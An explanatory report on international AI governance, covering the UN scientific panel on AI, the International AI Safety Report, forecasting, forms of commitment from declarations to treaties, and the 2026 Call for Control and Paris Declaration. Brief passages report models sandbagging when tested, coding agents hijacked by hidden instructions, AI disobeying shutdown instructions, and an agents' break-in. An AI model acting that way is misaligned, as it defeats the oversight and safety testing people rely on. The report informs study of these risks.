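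In the early 1980s, negotiators on the ozone layer faced separate American and European assessments with different estimates. In 1986 about 150 scientists from 11 countries published a joint assessment, which gave the governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol a common starting point. A joint assessment of AI can establish which facts governments accept and exactly what their experts disagree about, even where nobody can estimate the probability of a risk.

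### Members and mandate of the UN panel

The UN set up a scientific panel on AI to produce a joint assessment of the evidence. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General picked 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

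The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the scientific panel's members. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states didn't vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

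The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. American opposition is a serious weakness for the panel, because the United States has more frontier developers than any other country. But the United States objected to the UN's role, not to any scientific finding, since the panel hadn't yet published one.

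Companies may also influence the panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. These members add to the panel's knowledge of how companies build and test frontier models, but they also help to judge their own employers' products.

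The panel reviews existing research and is not allowed to recommend policies. It publishes a report every year and can issue shorter briefs in between, such as its September 2026 brief on the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can study whether a model would help terrorists make a biological weapon, but not whether the model would help an army make one.

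### What the panel reported in July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that capabilities are advancing rapidly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The length of software tasks that AI can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need, has doubled every four to seven months. On AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers when the work takes up to two hours, but their success rate falls on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a minimum, because AI has improved since researchers published them.

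Safeguards are weaker. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, set their own thresholds for withholding a model, and choose most of the test data that government experts see. Some models can tell when somebody is testing them, so they could hide a dangerous ability by scoring badly on purpose. Outsiders can also hijack AI agents. Attackers got popular coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents read.

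The panel also listed questions that it couldn't answer with confidence. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise people need to make biological weapons, but scientists don't know how far this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence of how well they work. Negotiators who base a treaty on an existing practice may therefore be adopting one that doesn't work.

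### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and leads its writing team of more than 30 people. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. The 29 countries included China but not the United States. The advisers gave technical feedback, as did reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the writers had the final say over the text.

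Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the International AI Safety Report in 2026. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and makes more use of scenarios and forecasts. The UN panel covers more subjects, including AI's benefits, children's rights and the languages in which AI performs poorly.

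Agreement between the safety report and the UN panel's assessment is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the report and sit on the panel, and the panel cites the report for several of its claims. However, the safety report did include sceptics, with Sayash Kapoor in its writing group and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser.

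### Wording for confidence and disagreement

The UN panel's report represents a broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, a journalist and the panel's other co-chair, described the result at the launch as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

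Consensus makes a report credible, but it can leave out dangers that scientists understand poorly. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists couldn't yet estimate them, and a hurried reader could easily have mistaken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

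The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary to reduce misunderstandings about uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. When it can't justify a probability, it states its confidence in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The confidence scale suits AI better. The UN panel's report uses neither scale. It warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but readers can't tell whether most members think this is probable or only possible. Britain urged the members to agree on how to handle evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure.

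Such wording became important in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also warned of an "existential threat to humanity". When a journalist asked members of the UN panel about Coxon's claim, Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people describe AI either as the end of the world or as nothing to worry about. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only extrapolate, on which experts still disagree.

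Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reported these remarks. Chen (2026) went further in the headline *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("UN experts refute AI doomsday theory"). But the members had criticised how people talk about the risk, and none was quoted as calling it zero. By contrast, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%.

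People who fear an early catastrophe can point out that AI already writes most of the code for new AI systems. Bengio said at the July launch that this could accelerate progress until each generation of AI designs a better one. Some people at AI companies expect that to happen within 18 months to two years, though Bengio takes no position on the date. People who expect slower progress can cite shortages of energy and good data, and AI agents' failures on long tasks.

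The evidence supports neither Coxon's date of 2030 nor Huang's estimate of zero. Laboratory tests have shown AI systems disobeying instructions to avoid shutdown, and Bengio told reporters that science can't currently guarantee against catastrophic harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Human extinction by 2030 would require several further steps that nobody has observed. Coxon's statement is evidence only of what developers believe, and Barral and Huang both work for companies that profit from AI.

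### Questions without past data

Assessors have four main ways to study events that have never happened.

Scenarios, such as the OECD's four paths to 2030, help governments test policies against several futures, but they can't show how much to spend on preparing for each.

Expert surveys show where people disagree and sometimes why. In one large survey that the UN panel cites, the median economist expected American productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year to 2030, and by 1.9% to 2% a year if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when experts assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they disagreed about how the economy would absorb AI. Better evidence about AI's capabilities therefore wouldn't have resolved it.

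Capability tests measure what a system can do now. Testers give it a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and compare its results with those of people or earlier systems. The score can be too high if the system memorised the answers during training, or too low if the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Tests also can't show whether anyone will misuse that ability.

Forecasts give the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date, so anyone can check them later. In 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely it was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3% and AI experts said 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

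The Brier score measures such errors. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

AI experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Both groups therefore did much worse on this question than if they had answered 50%. A single question is weak evidence, because events with a probability of 8.6% happen about one time in twelve. Experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, but forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress too. In the mid-2010s, many expected driverless cars to be common by 2020.

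Assessors cannot score a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it, so they can ask for forecasts of earlier events instead, such as the first time an AI agent copies itself to outside computers without permission. If they publish each forecaster's record, governments would know which forecasters had been accurate on related questions, though skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to rare disasters.

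### Government approval or scientific independence

The three assessments give governments very different amounts of control.

| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | A chair and a writing team of more than 30 | Hundreds of scientists, whom IPCC leaders choose mainly from governments' nominees |
| Subject | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
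| Role of governments | Appoint the members and give views at briefings | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Help set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| Time between reports | One year | About one year | Six to seven years for a full cycle |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to dismiss findings that their own delegates accepted. This also lets them remove material. In 2014 they deleted charts of emissions by countries' income group from a summary, although the full report kept them. Approval doesn't guarantee support, either. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" that report.

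Oweke describes a similar dispute over the AI panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running it and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it, and they largely won. Bengio defends this separation from governments, arguing that people distort facts when they mix them with preferences. He cites the political wrangling over IPCC summaries. But the separation also lets a government that dislikes the AI panel's findings say it never agreed to them.

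The speed of AI progress favours independent assessment. If the length of tasks that AI can finish kept doubling every seven months, the slower of the two rates, it would grow more than a thousandfold during a six-year IPCC cycle. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks, using data up to May 2026, and plans its next annual report for May 2027. But working quickly limits review. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, and Oweke notes that its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

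Governments could have some influence on the assessment, without a veto, by submitting questions at the start and written comments on a draft. The scientists could publish every comment with their reply. The IPCC already publishes the comments on its drafts. Governments that objected would get a public answer, and readers could see whether a change had a scientific reason.

### Signs of a failing assessment

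Negotiators who rely on an assessment should watch for several warning signs:

- The report comes late, or its figures are old when it appears. A year's delay is enough for AI to finish tasks several times longer than those the report describes.
- Governments or companies change the conclusions, and nobody outside can compare the final text with the scientists' draft.
- The scientists can study only released models. Companies use more advanced versions internally, and in 2026 some developers limited their strongest cybersecurity models to selected organisations. Some methods of detecting deception also require access to a model's internal workings.
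- A leading AI power stays away. The United States voted against the UN panel's members and is missing from the countries that nominated advisers to the safety report.
- Funding depends on a few donors. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the panel's early work, and the resolution tells the UN to support it from existing resources.
- Successive editions report the same disagreement, but nobody has paid for the research that might resolve it.

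## Choosing between principles, good practices, norms, standards and treaties

Governments that agree about a risk still have to decide how firmly to commit to managing it. They can write a vague declaration within weeks, but it may change nothing. A detailed treaty may take a decade, and the countries with the most advanced AI may refuse to join it. There are many options in between, because a commitment can be strict in one respect and loose in another.

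### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, place international commitments on three scales:

- Obligation is how far a commitment binds the parties in law.
- Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do, may do or must not do.
- Delegation is how much authority they give a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes.

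International commitments vary in how binding they are, how precise they are and how much authority they delegate, and a commitment can be high on one scale and low on another. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which Cold War rivals set out rules for security and human rights in Europe, is moderately precise but not binding.

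A treaty can therefore be vaguer than a declaration. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its duties were general appeals to act. Abbott and colleagues rate the non-binding 1992 Forest Principles as more precise. The scales also don't measure how much a commitment demands, since a declaration and a treaty can contain the same words.

A vague rule combined with strong delegation can be useful for unpredictable risks. Abbott and colleagues call this combination a common and effective response to uncertainty. Their example is the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890 that prohibits restraints of trade in a few lines and lets courts decide what counts as one. Its drafters couldn't foresee software companies, but courts have applied the law to them. An AI treaty could similarly require states to keep frontier models under human control and let an agency decide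 what this involves.

States would have to trust such an agency. Negotiators who don't trust it may ask for detailed rules, which leave it less to decide. *The Concept of International Delegation* makes the related point that high precision may indicate low delegation. But the details of an AI agreement will go out of date first.

### What each form gains and gives up

| Form | Speed | Participation | Credibility | Ease of change |
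|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in a declaration | Weeks to months | Often wide, because each government can interpret them | Low, because it is hard to show that anyone has broken one | Easy: governments issue a new text |
| Good practice | Weeks to months | Mostly organisations with the skills to follow it | Depends on evidence that it works | Very easy |
| Norm | Often decades, and nobody can set the date | Can become almost universal | High once violators expect criticism | Hard: nobody has the power to amend it |
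| Technical standard | About three years at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | National standards bodies, with many experts from companies | High if independent auditors check compliance | Moderate: ISO reviews its standards at least every five years |
| Treaty | Years to negotiate and often years to ratify | Only states that consent | Highest if the text is precise and somebody checks compliance | Hard: amendments usually need states' consent |

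The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote its Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers in about five months in 2023. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, took about two years to negotiate its AI convention, and states then had to ratify it. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the British research programme K4DD, explains that non-binding agreements attract more participants because breaking them carries no built-in penalty. The lack of a penalty also gives other countries less reason to believe the promises.

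Governments sometimes refuse non-binding texts too, and making a text softer doesn't help if a government objects to its direction. Britain cited its "national interest" when it declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. At the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against "excessive regulation".

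Strict rules can also increase opposition. Abbott and colleagues cite research suggesting that more legalised trade rules can set back free trade. One reason is that precise terms show each industry what it would lose, so its lobbyists know what to fight. A binding limit on training compute would likewise show the few companies large enough to reach it what they would lose.

A non-binding text may be enough for a coordination game, such as choosing a common format for test results. A promise to delay a profitable model is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so the parties need a way to detect and penalize cheating.

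### Six existing instruments

The OECD AI Principles are among the vaguest of these instruments. By 2024, 47 governments, counting the European Union, had agreed to promote inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. No outside body rules on whether a government has complied.

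The G7's Hiroshima code asks developers to take 11 actions, including testing their models, protecting them from theft and publishing the models' limitations. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework, a questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code. Twenty organisations had answered by September 2025. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them. Japan and France reaffirmed their support for the Hiroshima process in April 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

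Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and later signatories brought the total to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit and to state the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. However, each company sets its own threshold, and no outside body can enforce the commitments.

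ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42. According to K4DD, the committee has 60 member countries, with one vote each. The committee's standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting faults. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. However, the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a certificate is not evidence that an organisation's models are safe.

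The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such a risk. Under the chapter, developers must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also report serious incidents, in some cases within two days. Developers define the levels of risk they will accept, though the European Commission can challenge them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that refuse are still bound by the Act, which allows the Commission to fine developers from August 2026.

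The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty that requires states to assess and reduce AI's risks to all three and to provide remedies for people whose rights AI has violated. By autumn 2025, the European Union and more than a dozen states, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, had signed it, but none had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

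The convention also has large exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and states needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also doesn't cover research on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it might not apply if a developer lost control of a model during research. For private companies, a state can apply the convention's duties directly or choose other measures.

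| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | None in law | Low | Low: the OECD collects information |
| Hiroshima code | None in law | Low to moderate | Low: the OECD publishes companies' reports |
| Seoul commitments | None in law | Moderate: a deadline, but companies choose the thresholds | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None, unless a law or contract requires it | High for management, with no limit on risk | Moderate: auditors certify compliance |
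| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding | High | High: the European Commission enforces the AI Act |
| Council of Europe convention | High once in force, for states that ratify | Low | Low: a conference of the parties reviews progress |

None of the six is at once binding, precise and worldwide. The EU's rules come closest, because they apply to foreign companies that sell models in the EU. But their influence abroad depends on the size of the European market, and they don't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use outside the EU.

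### How a norm spreads

Governments can help a norm spread. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a three-stage "life cycle" of norms.

In the first stage, emergence, committed people known as norm entrepreneurs persuade some governments to accept a new rule of behaviour. If enough governments accept it, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which other governments join because they want a good reputation, even if nobody at home is demanding the norm. In the last stage, internalisation, officials and professionals follow the norm out of habit and stop debating it.

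Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of all states. Which states adopt the norm also matters, because some norms can't achieve their purpose without particular countries. In May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 signed a treaty against them that December. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but many armies stopped using the weapon. The norm later weakened where governments felt threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

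Common behaviour is easy to mistake for a norm. If most frontier developers test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, they may do so because they think they owe it to others or simply to avoid lawsuits. When a company skips the tests, there is probably a norm if other developers criticise it and it makes excuses, but testing was only a habit if nobody objects.

### How soft law hardens

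Soft law can become binding when treaties or contracts include it, or when national legislators copy it into law. Courts can also treat a soft law rule as customary international law, which binds states because they follow it consistently and believe they must.

Human rights agreements have taken more than one of these forms. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of aspirations, with little precision and weak institutions. States later wrote many of its rights into a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant defines the rights in more detail and has a committee to review compliance. Abbott and colleagues add that the declaration influenced customary law and several national constitutions. But the move to binding law was slow and incomplete. Governments adopted the covenant in 1966, it entered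 into force in 1976, and China has signed but never ratified it.

The non-binding Forest Principles have not led to a global forest treaty. Before the 1992 Rio conference, the United States and European countries wanted a treaty. Malaysia, India and other developing countries saw this as a threat to their control of their own resources, so governments settled for a non-binding text at the conference. They discussed a treaty for years afterwards, but in 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted another non-binding instrument.

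When the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration, it also asked for a draft covenant, whereas at Rio governments agreed only to keep the Forest Principles under review. Two cases can't prove that a mandate to negotiate leads to a treaty, especially as the dispute over forests was economic and would have made any treaty difficult. But they do suggest checking whether a new declaration includes a next step, a date and somebody responsible.

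### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for human control of frontier AI. It began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland and the president of the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The list stayed open, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

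The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) begins with the principle that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", then makes three requests. Its main verb is "call for", so the leaders ask for action without promising any.

The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory" testing before deployment and independent evaluation. No companies signed the appeal, so it binds none of them. The leaders could make testing mandatory through national law, but they don't commit to doing so. They also want evaluators to have "sufficient" access to models, but don't define how much that is.

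The signatories say that governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and "ensure" that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They are partly addressing themselves. "Ensure" is a strong verb, but they set no deadline or budget.

Finally, the leaders want UN member states to "explore" creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the most ambitious request but also the most weakly worded, since a single meeting would count as exploring. The text also doesn't specify any threshold or who would choose one.

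### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together to agree on the Paris Declaration. Official lists of the signatories differ. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society bodies, and noted that the text was still open. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted one of the companies, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The extra states probably joined late, although both lists give 9 November as the date of signature.

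Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States didn't sign the Paris Call. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

The published texts also differ. The signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, according to the Dutch version and the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée, the French president's office. The Canadian version leaves out verification.

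Unlike the Call for Control, the Paris Declaration contains promises by its own signatories. The verbs show how firm each one is.

| Subject | Who would act | Verb | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | The deadline and any common limit on risk |
| Publication of test findings | All signatories | "agree to publish" | The date, and who decides which findings are too sensitive |
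| Safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | The standards, which national authorities choose |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Whether anyone will change the law |
| Models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | How much detail, and when |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | Commit to "support" | When it is "appropriate and proportionate" |
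| Mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | When a developer must use them |
| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | What anyone will do about it |
| A mechanism for co-operating on incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" of exploring it | Whether it will exist |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | The deadline |

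The clause on shutdown mechanisms is the most concrete. It applies during training and to models that a company uses internally, so it covers periods when customers and most regulators can't see the model. But it doesn't identify any event that would require a shutdown, so a developer could install the mechanism, never use it and still keep its promise.

Under the clause on evaluation, developers support outside evaluation only where it is appropriate and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives outside testers little access today could continue to do so. "Strict compliance" with safety standards also means little in a country whose authorities haven't adopted or recognised any.

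CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. A government that breaks it violates no treaty. Companies may face more legal risk, because consumer law in some countries treats a broken public promise as deception. American regulators have used this argument against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

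The Finnish launch list and the Dutch list together contain 24 countries. If Finnemore and Sikkink are right that the tipping point is a third of states, or 64 of the UN's 193 members, a norm among states is still at an early stage. A norm among developers could spread faster because there are few of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Paris text, so if Google or Meta joined, it would matter more than the signatures of several countries without a frontier developer.

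### Preparation or replacement

Supporters of soft law often see it as preparation for binding rules. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argue that treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. They expect progress to begin with non-binding agreements, some of which may later become binding law. They also warn that overlapping institutions can leave gaps, and that dissatisfied countries may "forum shop", taking an issue to whichever body suits them best.

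There is already some evidence that non-binding principles and commitments on AI prepare the way for later rules. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define AI in words close to the OECD's non-binding definition. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul also resemble those that the EU code now requires. In both cases, legislators and officials could start from wording that governments or companies had already accepted.

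In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favour, for now, many networks of governments, companies and experts over a central, binding system, because networks can adapt quickly and if one fails, others can continue. Duplication also lets governments see which approach works. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body. They admit that the internet's engineers had to add security later, which is a serious drawback if the risk is an irreversible catastrophe.

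Others fear that soft law replaces binding rules. A government can point to a declaration when voters demand action, and a company to its voluntary commitments when legislators propose a law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers consider voluntary commitments and broad principles insufficient, because advanced AI gets less oversight than other high-risk industries. It proposes a treaty under which a network of government safety institutes would audit any model above a threshold of training compute and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

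Scholefield and colleagues also identify a difficulty for their proposal, which is that tests of AI models are immature. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that these tests can't certify a system as safe, so a treaty that required models to pass a particular test could give governments false confidence. This is a reason to give the institutes discretion instead of writing today's tests into the treaty, but it doesn't justify keeping the whole arrangement voluntary.

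The dispute is hard to settle from historical cases because states tend to choose soft law for subjects on which they disagree. The Forest Principles may have reduced the pressure on governments to negotiate a treaty, but governments had already failed to agree on one. Showing that soft law replaced a treaty would require evidence that enough states had been ready to accept binding terms. There is little sign of such readiness for frontier AI, since the United States and China have signed neither of the 2026 texts.

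Both texts could still prepare for stronger rules, because they put incident reporting and independent evaluation on the diplomatic agenda. But neither includes a mandate to negotiate like the one the General Assembly gave in 1948. Signatories could add such a mandate without reopening the rest of either text, by naming a body to draft common reporting rules and setting a date for its first proposal.

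### A procedure for choosing a form

Negotiators can choose a form for a particular risk by answering six questions. The screening of orders for synthetic DNA is a useful example.

1. Who has to do what? DNA suppliers have to check their customers and the sequences they order. Governments have to make sure that every supplier does so.
2. Would the parties comply if they expected others to? If so, a standard or a declaration may be enough. Screening costs money and can drive customers to a cheaper rival, so suppliers need a legal duty.
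3. Can anyone describe the right conduct precisely? If so, negotiators can refer to a standard, and ISO already has one for gene synthesis that covers screening. If not, they should write a broad duty and let a competent body interpret it.
4. Which parties are indispensable? For screening, these are the countries with suppliers. If one refuses a treaty, the others can start with a declaration it will accept, or bind themselves and restrict trade with suppliers that don't screen.
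5. Which parts will go out of date? A list of dangerous sequences will change often, so it belongs in a standard or an annex that experts can update. The duty to screen can go in the treaty itself.
6. What happens next if the first text is soft? It should include a date for reviewing the evidence, a body to draft stronger rules, and the conditions under which governments will begin negotiating a treaty.

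## Writing rules for dangers that cannot yet be described

A list of dangerous DNA sequences can include only those already known to be dangerous. Rules for frontier AI have the same limitation, because next year's models may have abilities nobody has thought to test for. Negotiators have four main ways to write rules that still apply when the technology changes.

| Technique | What the rule does | AI dangers it suits | Where it fails |
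|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a purpose | Forbids making or keeping something for hostile ends | Deliberate misuse, such as designing a biological weapon | Accidents and loss of control, which nobody intends |
| Ban an outcome (a red line) | Forbids a particular use or behaviour | Dangers that people can describe in advance, such as an AI system launching nuclear weapons | Harms that nobody has imagined |
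| Require a process | Makes developers look for dangers and deal with what they find | Harms that nobody has imagined | Developers who do the paperwork without looking hard |
| Set a threshold | Starts a duty when a measurement reaches a stated level | Picking out the few models that need close attention | Dangers that the measurement doesn't track |

### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars states from developing, producing or keeping germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general-purpose criterion.

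Botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, is the active ingredient of Botox. A clinic may keep the tiny amounts its doctors inject, but a government that stored kilograms would break the Biological Weapons Convention unless it had a peaceful reason.

Because the criterion doesn't depend on a list, it covers weapons that nobody had invented when states signed. Scientists first gave bacteria new genes in the laboratory in 1973, and the biological convention needed no amendment to cover engineered germs. The chemical convention has lists, but only to specify which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. Novichok nerve agents weren't on the lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the attack was still a use of chemical weapons under the convention. States added the agents to the lists the following year.

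Both conventions already apply to AI. The 1972 treaty prohibits a government from using an AI model to design a biological weapon and requires it to stop people on its territory from doing the same. Negotiators could also forbid states to build or supply AI systems for causing mass casualties, a ban that would cover future kinds of AI as well as today's.

The criterion would work less well for AI than for toxins. A kilogram of botulinum toxin is evidence of a hostile purpose because no clinic needs that much, but AI models have no equivalent of quantity. A model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a virus, and its owner can always say it is for vaccines. Purposes are hard to check even for biological agents. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. A ban on hostile purposes also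 does nothing about a developer that loses control of a model it built for peaceful ones.

### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. No army had used blinding lasers widely, although a Chinese company had offered one for sale and the United States had been developing its own.

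The governments could act early because they could describe both the weapon and the injury. They also gave up little military capability, because their armies kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors. The protocol does not cover blindness that these lasers cause incidentally. Talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 have not produced a ban, partly because those weapons are expected to give a much larger military advantage and governments disagree about how much human control is enough.

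Blinding lasers were therefore a danger that governments foresaw. The closest AI equivalent is from 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule is easy to describe, and neither government had much to gain from breaking it.

### Two proposals for red lines

The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes between red lines that limit what people do with AI and those that limit what AI systems do by themselves. The first kind could prohibit harmful uses such as mass surveillance, and the second could prohibit harmful behaviours such as breaking into computers without instructions.

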